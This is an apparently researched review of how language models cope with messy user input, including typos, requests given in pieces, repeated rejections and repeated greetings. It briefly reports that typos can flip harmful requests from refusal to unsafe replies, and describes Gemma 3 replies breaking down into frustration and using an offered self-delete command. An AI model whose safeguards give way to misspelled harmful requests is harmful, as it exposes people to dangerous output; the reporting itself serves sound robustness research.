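The bigger difference from real use is probably the number of errors. *Adding typos made Haiku's accuracy go up*, a blog post about an experiment with Claude models, puts the human typo rate at about 3% and reports that models are mostly robust in that range. In the post's 24-word example, a 4% typo rate produces errors in three words, or about 12% of them, which is roughly where Hu and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall. At 16%, the highest rate in the experiment, twelve words have errors. This evidence suggests that ordinary typing mostly has too few errors to change accuracy much.

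The best estimate from stored prompts is that about one in eight contains a typo. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of roughly 14% for health searches. If 14% of prompts had typos, and each suffered the full 4.3-point loss of Claude Opus 4.5 on Brittlebench, average accuracy would fall by 0.14 × 4.3, or about 0.6 points. Even that is probably too high, since few people misspell every second word. But the loss would not be spread evenly. Someone with dyslexia, or someone typing in a second language on a cracked phone, could make enough typos in every message for accuracy to fall steeply.

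### Refusals and medical text

Typos can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, made realistic small changes, such as typos and rewordings, to harmful requests and sent them to several open models. Some replies flipped from unsafe to a safe refusal, and others flipped the opposite way. These flips could cancel out in the overall rate of unsafe replies, but they still matter to a developer who has tested one wording of a dangerous request and assumes that the model will treat a misspelled version the same way. Some replies would change even if the identical request were sent twice, so a count of flips should be compared with that baseline.

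In medicine, Joshi and colleagues expected noise to do more harm than it did. They added typos, words that sound alike (such as "heel" for "heal") and missing words to three kinds of text: tweets to classify by sentiment, medical abstracts to classify by disease, and questions about clinical notes. The models were a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. Their headline result is that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, where "stable" means a loss of less than 5% of the original score. That total counts some runs several times, once for each way of scoring them. With one score per run, the results for each kind of damage are:

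| Damage | Improved | Stable | Worse | Lost more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Results were stable or better in 15 of the 24 runs with typos, even though the nominal typo rates were high, at 10% to 50%. Missing words did the most harm, probably because they are harder to recover than a misspelled word like "diabtes".

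Some of the improvements occurred because typos obscured words that had led the model away from the expected label. The dataset labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer as digestive diseases, but the model classified it as a tumour. When typos hit "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the dataset's label, though a doctor might well have preferred the original answer. The texts were also not messages from patients, so the results don't show how a chatbot would respond to a worried person describing symptoms in a hurry.

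### When typos seem to help

*Adding typos made Haiku's accuracy go up* reports results on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with typos added and the models' extended thinking turned off. At a typo rate of 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9% and that of the smaller Claude Haiku rose by 22%. Other small models, from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families, showed no such gain, and neither did Haiku on two other benchmarks.

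The grader caused Haiku's gain. Both Claude models often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the grader scored only the last. With more typos in the prompt, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the grader scored its real answer more often. When the researchers graded every block, the gain disappeared. Opus's loss was measured with the same grader, so it may also be partly an artefact. The typos changed the form of Haiku's replies, but a user reading the whole reply would have found it no more correct than before.

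### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the model fix the spelling before it answers. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* (2024) reports a small experiment with deliberate typos in key words, in which this step raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 88.8% to 92.0%. Newer models may gain less.

Letting a model reason before it answers can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 mathematics problems with its thinking mode off and on. Typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered its score by 6.8 points without thinking and 1.8 with it, and thinking eliminated the loss from randomly replaced letters. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step through their multiple-choice questions, the average loss from damaged words shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. They found that the damage also made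 the reasoning worse. The two tests differ in model, task and kind of damage, and the first is very small, so reasoning probably helps with mathematics problems that contain typos and may not help much elsewhere.

Automatic clean-up can make answers worse if it does more than correct spelling. Hu and colleagues also imitated dictation tools that tidy up speech before sending it to the model. When the tool compressed the question into concise textbook style, the models scored 24% lower than they did on clean text, a far larger drop than any of the keyboard errors caused in the main test. The compressed text had often lost something the model needed. Thinking mode made the drop in score larger.

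Other remedies have done little. Zhao, Liu and colleagues put up to five worked examples in the prompt, which improved scores in two of the three model families, but typos still lowered scores by about as much as before. Hu and colleagues tried light additional training on questions phrased as casual speech. Stronger training closed the gap between casual and clean questions mainly by lowering the clean score, from 60.9% to 58.0%, and weaker training did not close it. They did not try training at the scale of a commercial developer, which could mix misspelled and clean prompts from the start.

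*When Punctuation Matters* (2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing five methods on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 tasks. Some of the methods retrain the model, and others change only the prompt. However, the paper tests them against changes in prompt format, and a method that makes a model less sensitive to a moved colon may not help it with typos such as "rwite a discription".

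## What happens when users say too little, or say it in pieces?

Unlike most misspelled requests, an underspecified request leaves out information the model needs to fulfil it. For example, a shop owner might ask a model to "write a description for this jacket" when she also wants it under 50 words and aimed at cyclists. She may add those requirements over her next few messages, or never mention them. Most experiments cover the case where the user adds the missing details later, because researchers can then compare the result with what the model does when it gets everything at once.

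### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The best-known of these experiments comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks from existing benchmarks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. The test then had four steps:

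1. A language model cut each instruction into pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them. The first piece gives the overall aim and each later piece adds a detail. Together they contain the same information as the original.
2. GPT-4o-mini served as the user simulator, a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. It had all the pieces and the conversation so far, picked the piece that fitted best, and reworded it to suit. It revealed at most one piece per turn.
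3. The model under test replied however it liked. Nothing in its instructions indicated that more information was coming.
4. Whenever a reply contained a full answer, a program scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

In one control, the model received the original instruction in a single message. In the other, it received all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The second control tests whether splitting and rewording the instruction lost any information, and these changes seem to have lost little, since models' scores on the list were 95.1% of their scores on the original.

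Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that the scoring favoured the piecemeal conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer in a conversation and so had several attempts, compared with one in the controls.

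### Twenty-five points or 39%

The paper's introduction gives the average fall as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, while its abstract gives an average drop of 39%. One reason for the difference is that the 39% is relative to the starting score. Measured that way, the fall from 90% to 65% is 28%.

The rest comes from the averaging. The 39% figure averages each model's percentage losses on the individual tasks, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. GPT-4o fell from 93.8 to 67.9 on mathematics, a loss of 26 points or 28%. On summaries it fell from 23.9 to 10.6, a loss of 13 points but 56%.

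The 39% matches the paper's detailed results, but the 90% and 65% seem to be loose round figures, because the detailed results don't average out to them. Across all 15 models, the mean score on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers fell from 84% to 49%.

Laban and colleagues then split the loss into two parts. Let $S$ be the ten scores, from 0 to 100, that a model gets on repeated runs of one instruction. Aptitude $A$ is roughly its score on a good run, and unreliability $U$ is the distance between a good run and a bad one:

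$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only five of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, so the entire loss counts as lost reliability. If it had failed all ten runs with the pieces, the entire loss would have counted as lost aptitude.

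On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. When the instruction came in pieces, a model's good and bad runs on it were about 50 points apart. Laban and colleagues conclude that models keep most of their ability but become less consistent. That is a fair reading, but their definition of aptitude is generous. On a right-or-wrong task, a model that succeeds in only two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 under the usual way of computing percentiles. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that models can still solve most of these problems sometimes.

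### The snowball problem

One of the mathematics problems shows what a model has to do as the pieces arrive. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60?

A user who gives the problem in pieces first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and that he wants 60. A model that answers at this point will sensibly calculate 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The last message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour, and the correct answer is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

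A model that has already answered "3 hours" has that answer and its working in the context, and it must discard both and start again from the rates. If it only adjusts the old answer, it gets the wrong result. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, and making 24 more at 20 an hour takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. But more snowballs melt during the extra time, so Jay still falls short.

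Laban and colleagues found that models in the conversations often answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then built on their own wrong answers. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more guesses.

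Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own earlier replies matter. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark, replaced every reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but on right-or-wrong tasks about half of the failures became successes (303 of 595) and 15% of the successes became failures (195 of 1,329). Some answers would have changed on any second run, but chance doesn't explain the differences between tasks. Scores rose by 22 points for software commands and fell by 13 for Python functions, where an earlier draft is presumably worth keeping.

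Models can do some tasks just as well when the input comes in pieces. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than with the whole document. Each pair of sentences can be translated separately, and later pairs don't require redoing earlier ones. The shop owner's ten garment descriptions are similar, as long as each message includes everything about its garment. Models have trouble when a late detail changes the whole answer.

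### What restating the request does

If scattered information is the problem, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In one, the user ended with a message that restated every piece of information and asked for another attempt. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier pieces each time they added a new one.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
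|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated every time | 61.8% | 65.3% |

For GPT-4o, restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, and repeating at every turn recovered about a fifth. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with the final restatement than with the single-message control, although both contain the same information. They differ in that the restatement comes after the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own failed attempts.

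Two simpler fixes helped less. Warning the model that the request might be incomplete and come over several turns raised scores by about 1%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, made single-message answers much more consistent, but unreliability in the piecemeal conversations was still around 30 points.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again in a new chat. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything said so far and pasting the result there. When the shop owner types "try again" under a disappointing description, she continues the old chat without consolidating her instructions.

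Software could consolidate the request for her. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a second model between the user and the assistant. It rewrote the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant answered only that version. The rewriting followed rules that another model had derived from a few past failures. With GPT-5.2, this raised the average score from 48.5% to 72.6%, recovering more than half of what the model had lost. A system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation hardly helped in a test with GPT-4o-mini.

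Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That may be true of real users who never mention the cyclists. It doesn't fit this benchmark, because the user has supplied every piece by the end, and their own rewriting model did well using only those pieces. The rules that model followed came from the same benchmark, whose simulated user is very uniform, so it might do less well with real people.

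Two training studies suggest that the gap can shrink. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards a model for right answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer, and its models beat the baselines on every task. Tuning small models to imitate a stronger model's replies was not effective. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to behave the same way when it gets information in pieces as it already does when it gets everything at once, and concludes from tests on five models that this kind of failure is "largely closeable". Both studies rely largely on the same benchmark, which has about 100 instructions per task.

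### Newer models

The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated it on these newer models. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the new drop is relative to performance when models get all the pieces in one message. On that basis, the original drop would have been roughly 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

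The study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues is less encouraging. They used only the four right-or-wrong tasks and put the pieces in a logical order, which ought to have made the tasks easier. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% when it got the whole instruction at once and 48.5% when it got the instruction in pieces, a loss of about 43 points. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, lost 33 points.

Li and colleagues covered all six tasks in September 2026 and scored only the final reply. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. These losses aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures. GPT-4o lost 28 points on the same six tasks in the original experiment, nine more than here, so the way researchers run the test changes the result by more than the gap between GPT-4o and Luna. Within this study, the newer commercial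 models, Luna and Grok 4.5, lost only three to six points less than GPT-4o.

The effect also appears outside the original six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it on questions that require several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. *SCB* (2026) ran a spoken version on four commercial voice systems, which scored 5 to 25 points lower than when they heard all the pieces at once. But a fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in every condition, and GPT-4o Realtime scored higher with the pieces (76.6%) than with the original wording (70.0%).

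Together, these results suggest that the loss has probably shrunk a little in newer models but has not gone away. Its size depends heavily on the task and the set-up.

### Other kinds of difficult user

Real users do more than spread a complete request over several turns. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, RUT-Bench, around six ways in which users differ from an ideal user. To check that these occur in practice, they had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 English conversations from WildChat. It put 22.6% in one of the six categories, most often underspecification.

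RUT-Bench tests models that use software tools to do things like book an appointment or change an order. It has 234 tasks in 59 simulated environments. Each task has an ideal version and six altered ones, which a language model wrote by changing the ideal user's messages. The tested model succeeds only if it takes all the necessary actions in a permitted order and leaves the system in the right final state.

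None of the 19 models succeeded in more than 40% of all cases. The best, GPT-5.4, managed 37.3%. This is partly because the tasks are hard, since GPT-5.4 succeeded only 44% of the time with the ideal user. The averages for the five strongest proprietary models are:

| Kind of user | What changes in the messages | Success rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | – | 42.9% | – |
| Goal switching | Unrelated side requests interrupt the task | 39.3% | 8.4% |
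| Impatience and hostility | The tone becomes rude or pressing | 38.1% | 11.1% |
| Information overload | Irrelevant background surrounds the request | 35.9% | 16.3% |
| Contradictory constraints | Some conditions conflict | 33.7% | 21.5% |
| Fabricated parameters | The user asks for options that don't exist | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| Underspecification | Times, places or names are missing | 23.5% | 45.2% |

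The ordering makes sense because an impatient message still contains the date and the doctor's name, and a model can ignore the rudeness. When the date or name is missing, the model has to work it out from the rest of the conversation or look it up in the system before acting. Yang and colleagues found that models often did neither. Some changed records without first checking them, and others stopped early and asked the user to clarify.

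Counting the second behavior as a failure is debatable. The user's messages in RUT-Bench seem to be fixed in advance, with an average of 1.7 per task, so a clarifying question such as "Which doctor do you mean?" probably gets no useful answer. Yang and colleagues checked that the missing details could be inferred from context, but many real users would still rather answer a short question than have an assistant guess which appointment to cancel. Part of the 45.2% drop may therefore come from penalising reasonable questions.

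### Real conversations

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of real dialogue. They expect real losses to be worse, because real users also change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up. But many real people are more helpful than the simulated user in one way. If a model answers "3 hours" too soon, a person might object, while the simulated user just moves on to the next piece. Researchers have studied real users to see which difference matters more.

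The largest source, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), analyzes 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer chat service in April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers designed the questions and received only grouped results from Anthropic, which ran its own automated tool over the conversations. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed a user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations.

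In 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the cause was that the user left something out. In another 42.0%, several causes combined, as when the user left something out and the model then misread the request. Most of the rest came from the model alone, because it had limited abilities or invented facts. An incomplete request therefore played a part in up to about 30% of all conversations (0.497 × 0.608).

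That makes underspecification a common source of trouble in real use, but doesn't show how much it lowers accuracy. The researchers counted even a brief clarifying exchange that ended well as friction, and they didn't check whether answers were right. A language model did the labelling, and the researchers refined its instructions until it agreed with them on ten sample conversations for each question, which is a small test for a quarter of a million conversations.

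Users responded to friction very differently than in the simulation. In 78.7% of conversations with friction, they tried to fix it, usually by correcting the model or supplying what was missing. When they did this, the friction led to something useful, such as a clearer request, 61.8% of the time. Rewording the same request worked less well. Laban and colleagues' claim that models "get lost and do not recover" is therefore probably too strong for conversations in which the user pushes back. However, Shao and colleagues could not see people who gave up and opened a new chat, so actual outcomes may be somewhat worse.

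*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' medical questions and follow-ups. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But the second question is different from the first and may be harder. Without a control that puts everything in one message, we can't attribute all of the drop to the conversation format.

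A randomised trial comes closer to showing what happens when the public supplies the information. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

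Incomplete messages explain only some of that gap. Participants left out symptoms, but they also failed to take up the models' correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, which is a reason for caution about the results above that rely on simulated users.

When a programming request leaves out information, that information is often in the code itself. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) examined benchmarks that ask a model to fix bugs described in formal reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It rewrote the reports in the style of developers' messages to coding assistants, based on records of real use. It found that the original wording had overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% on public benchmarks and by about 10–16% on a private one. But public benchmarks may also have leaked into training data. If so, a familiar bug report could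 help a model recall the fix, and rewriting the report would remove that help as well as the detail. The private figure is therefore probably a better estimate of how much terse requests reduce performance.

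## What happens when a user sends the same thing again and again?

In most tests, repeating a request does no harm and sometimes improves the answer. Repeatedly telling a model it is wrong has a much larger effect, though mainly on one company's models.

Real users do both. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asked for "some promt for ask Ai to design to me wallpeper phone", got a reply, and sent the request again with only the word "Best" added. Another user asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more. Like the shop owner's "try again", these messages don't explain what was wrong with the last reply, if anything was.

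### Rejecting every answer

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models a task and then rejected whatever they answered, usually with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." The models were two sizes of Google's open Gemma 3, two versions of its Gemini 2.5, and one model each from the Qwen, OLMo, Claude, GPT and Grok families. Each model produced 4,000 replies under eight conditions, which fall into five groups:

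| Opening task | Rejections that follow | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable number puzzle | 2 neutral | 2,000 |
| Unsolvable number puzzle | 2 aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic | 600 |
| Unsolvable number puzzle | 7 neutral | 200 |
| Simple question of fact or opinion | 2 neutral | 400 |
| Real question from WildChat | 4 neutral | 800 |

In one of the puzzles, the model must turn 1/6 into 2/3 by adding 1/4, adding 1/6 and multiplying by 2, once each in any order, without ever reaching 1/3. Doubling first or adding 1/6 first gives 1/3, which is forbidden. Adding 1/4 first gives 5/12, and the remaining two operations then give 1 or 7/6, depending on their order. The user is therefore right to reject any solution the model proposes, and would be wrong only to reject the answer that the puzzle is impossible.

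A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10. A mild apology scores 1 or 2, "I give up" scores 3 or 4, and a complete breakdown scores 9 or 10. Soligo and colleagues count 5 or more as high frustration. To check the judge, they had GPT-5-mini rescore 260 randomly chosen replies with the same instructions. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.79 and were within one point of each other for 78% of the replies. The scale measures only the wording of a reply, and the study leaves open whether that wording reflects any internal state.

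Gemma 3 27B, the larger Gemma model, had the highest scores. Its mean score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns of puzzle conversation. More than 70% of these conversations reached the high range, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply that scored 6 includes the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and the most extreme replies break down into capital letters and crying emojis. Gemini's replies stayed mostly coherent but were full of self-criticism, like the loops Gemini users reported in 2025. On the WildChat questions, no model reached 5 until the third turn.

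*Model Drama*, a blog post drafted with help from Claude, objects that the scale counts firm disagreement as distress. One WildChat user had asked about a "De Monsa rule", which may not exist. After several rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it would not invent an answer and scored 4, while Grok 4.1 called the exchange an impasse and scored 6. The objection is fair, and the agreement between the two judges doesn't refute it, because both followed the same instructions. The scale can also score distress too low. A Gemma reply containing "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase" scored 0. But the models that pushed back almost never reached the high range in the eight-turn test, so rescoring their disagreement as calm would widen the gap between them and Gemma.

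### Whether this counts as ordinary input

Puzzles without solutions make up 70% of the test, and some of the rejections are insults, so it is reasonable to doubt that the results apply to harmless everyday use. Soligo and colleagues ran several variations that help to answer this. The results on the puzzles were:

| What changed | Mean frustration | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral rejections) | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 by turn 8 | Over 70% by turn 8 |
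| "Continue", "Okay" or "Go on" replaced the rejections | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| A placeholder replaced the model's earlier replies | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| The whole conversation arrived in one message | Reached 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% by turn 8 |

In the second row, which is the closest to low-effort input, the user types "okay" again and again while the model fails at an impossible task, and the model's replies stay calm. On WildChat questions, the mean score with these neutral messages was only about 0.2. Repetition and failure are therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the user has to keep telling the model that it is wrong.

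The model's own earlier replies seem to make the problem worse, since hiding them kept most scores low (third row). A later section covers why models continue patterns in their context. Laban and colleagues saw a similar build-up in their piecemeal conversations, where each new attempt at an answer tended to be longer than the last. Both results support the advice to open a new chat after a few failures.

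In *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Shah extended the test on Gemma 3 27B to 20 turns and found that insults such as "Are you stupid?" caused the model no more frustration than neutral rejections. With neutral rejections, the mean frustration score reached 8.0 on mathematics problems and 7.2 on 50 WildChat prompts. Shah also told the model in advance that it could run a command to delete itself if it got too frustrated. By turn 20 it had used the command in 49% of the mathematics conversations and 36% of the WildChat ones, but it almost never did so when the user accepted its answers. That instruction mentions frustration before the conversation begins, so these rates probably overstate what would happen in an ordinary chat.

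For Gemma 3, then, politely rejecting its answers to everyday questions is enough to produce the effect. But the simulated user is unusually persistent. It rejects right and wrong answers alike and never explains why, while most people would explain the problem or give up. Few WildChat conversations go past ten exchanges, and hardly any of those can consist entirely of rejections. Two or three bare rejections in a row are much more plausible, but on WildChat questions high scores were only beginning to appear at that point.

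### Base models and post-training

Soligo and colleagues next tried to find which stage of training produces the difference. They compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 32B and OLMo 32B. Base models are not trained for conversation, so the researchers gave every model the beginning of a reply to complete.

The beginnings came from 20 highly frustrated Gemma replies, half of them about puzzles. The researchers cut each reply at its first emotional phrase. They also used the first 20 tokens of each puzzle reply, where the text was still neutral, as a separate beginning. Claude reworded the beginnings so that Gemma's style would not influence the result. Each model wrote 50 continuations of every beginning.

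The three base models were broadly similar, and none averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles. On the text questions, OLMo's base model wrote highly frustrated continuations most often, at 14%, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Post-training reduced frustration in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. From the neutral beginnings, the tuned Gemma model wrote highly frustrated continuations 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base version and 0% for the tuned Qwen and OLMo models.

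The last comparison used only ten beginnings, so 6% and 2% are about 30 and 10 continuations out of 500. But the tuned models differed in the same directions in the other settings, so post-training is a likely source of the problem. Soligo and colleagues could not identify which part of post-training was responsible because they had no access to Google's tuning data or to intermediate versions of Gemma.

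### Repairing the model

A small amount of further training removed most of the frustration. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. Soligo and colleagues collected 280 pairs from Gemma's replies to the puzzles, each with a calm reply (a frustration score of 0 or 1) and a frustrated one (3 or more).

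Researchers added reassurance to the user's messages to get calm replies, for example by saying that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible would both be "wins", then removed it before training. Reassurance alone was not a reliable fix, since 10.5% of replies to the reassuring messages still scored 5 or more.

One pass through the 280 pairs cut the average share of high-frustration replies across the test conditions from 35% to 0.3%. *Gemma Needs Therapy*, a version of the study listed by the ICLR conference, reports a drop from 24.7% to 0.6%. The training pairs contained only puzzles, but the improvement carried over to ordinary questions, other tones of rejection and longer conversations. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

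Soligo and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies. Training Gemma on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 general examples did not reduce its frustration, and a variant that used replies in the style of an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased frustration. In the test with varied tones, the average reply grew from 447 words to 836 for the calm version and 1,074 for the teacher variant, while the DPO model averaged 433. Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer replies left more room for emotional language. Unlike imitation, DPO also included examples of what to avoid.

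The repair is better at preventing frustration than at stopping it once it has started. When the researchers gave the repaired model the start of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. They also worry that training away emotional language could teach a more capable model to hide whatever causes that language. In Gemma, at least, their measurements suggest that internal signs of negative emotion decreased along with the emotional language.

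Shah repaired the same model differently, by training it on 1,868 examples in which a calm answer followed a long run of rejections. The model had written most of these answers itself when shown the question without the rejections. After this training, no replies at turn 20 scored 5 or more. A developer could similarly train a model to answer other kinds of messy conversation as it would answer the clean version.

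Newer models may not need the repair. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejections with Gemma 4. Its scores still rose over the conversation and ended slightly above those of other companies' models, but they were far below Gemma 3's, and it never deleted itself. When they rewrote Gemma 4's first six replies to sound frustrated, its next replies were calm again, whereas Gemma 3 stayed frustrated. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed between the two models.

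Training can also teach models to improve their answers after a bare rejection. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), models were trained on problems where the only response to a wrong answer was a message like "Let's try again". Their accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14%, and they did no worse on the first try. In that training, a rejection always meant the answer was wrong, so a model could learn to rely on it, but real users sometimes reject correct answers.

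### Saying "hi" a hundred times

A user may also repeat a message that contains no task or complaint. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic reports what happened when a user sent only the word "hi" over and over.

The conversations tended to follow the same course. For about seven turns, the model's replies expressed confusion and mentioned the repetition. The replies then settled into a format, such as a story, fun facts or a newsletter, which became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Many stories built to a climax at a round number. In one, eleven animals from a land called "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The replies often included invitations to send another "hi" or to say something different. Eventually they shrank to one or two emojis, or to "hi".

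Earlier Claude models responded differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned the user that it would stop responding, then answered only "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 treated the greetings as a kind of meditation and invited the user to move on whenever they were ready. Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Anthropic describes its tests of the earlier models as "anecdotal one-off testing", so these responses may not be typical. It studied Mythos Preview at a larger scale, but the card illustrates the behavior with summaries and excerpts without measuring how often each pattern occurred.

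The unrequested stories, including a saga about ducks, are odd but harmless because the user had no task for them to interfere with. Like the "okay" messages sent to Gemma, the greetings contained no rejection, and Mythos Preview's replies grew more playful instead of more distressed. Such long runs of greetings must be rare in real use.

### Reusing a template

When the shop owner sends ten requests that differ only in the name of the garment, the earlier requests and replies act as worked examples for the next one. Few experiments test this directly. Researchers who work with chat logs more often remove templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* did so in part out of concern that near-copies would harm the model being trained. Templates are also difficult to remove completely. When Hicke and Tomlinson filtered templated conversations out of WildChat, the sudden spikes in its later traffic shrank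 by more than half, but an unusually large number of conversations remained, probably because their definition of a template misses some automated use.

The closest experiment is in *LLM Task Interference* (2024), which filled the conversation with examples of one task and then tested the model on either the same task or a different one. Earlier examples of the same task should normally help. Performance fell after a switch for some combinations of model and task, including some with large models. This suggests that the shop owner's tenth description is less risky than the unrelated question she asks next.

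Staying on one subject doesn't guarantee consistent answers, though. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. Some got a faulty answer in one conversation and a sound answer in another, generally more often when the conversation stayed on one topic. Some of those differences could be due to chance.

Repeating a question within one chat can also reduce a model's bias towards one answer. When a question calls for a random choice, models asked once per chat tend to pick the same option far too often. In *B-score* (2025), models whose previous answers stayed in the chat spread their choices almost evenly. This suits a user who wants variety, such as one asking for "20 more" camp themes.

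A template can also give different results in separate chats. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how several chatbots scored the same lists every day for weeks. Scores differed between two runs on the same day, and differed more from one day to the next, when the order of the items changed. The study attributes most of that extra difference to the order, because one day of news could hardly change a judgment of events from months before. The variation was modest. For most models, a model's scores for the same presidential action 25 days apart were closer to each other than to another model's scores on the same day.

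### Sending the prompt twice in one message

Someone who accidentally pastes a question twice may get a better answer. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) doubled every prompt and tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, which made ten tests per model and 70 in total.

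Doubling the prompt gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of the 70 tests and a significant loss in none. The threshold for significance was loose, at $p < 0.1$, but if doubling made no difference, chance would produce only about 3.5 improvements and 3.5 losses. Two of the benchmarks were designed for the study to show the benefit, and every model improved strongly on both. If those account for 14 of the improvements, the standard benchmarks still show 33 in 56 tests, which is a clear advantage.

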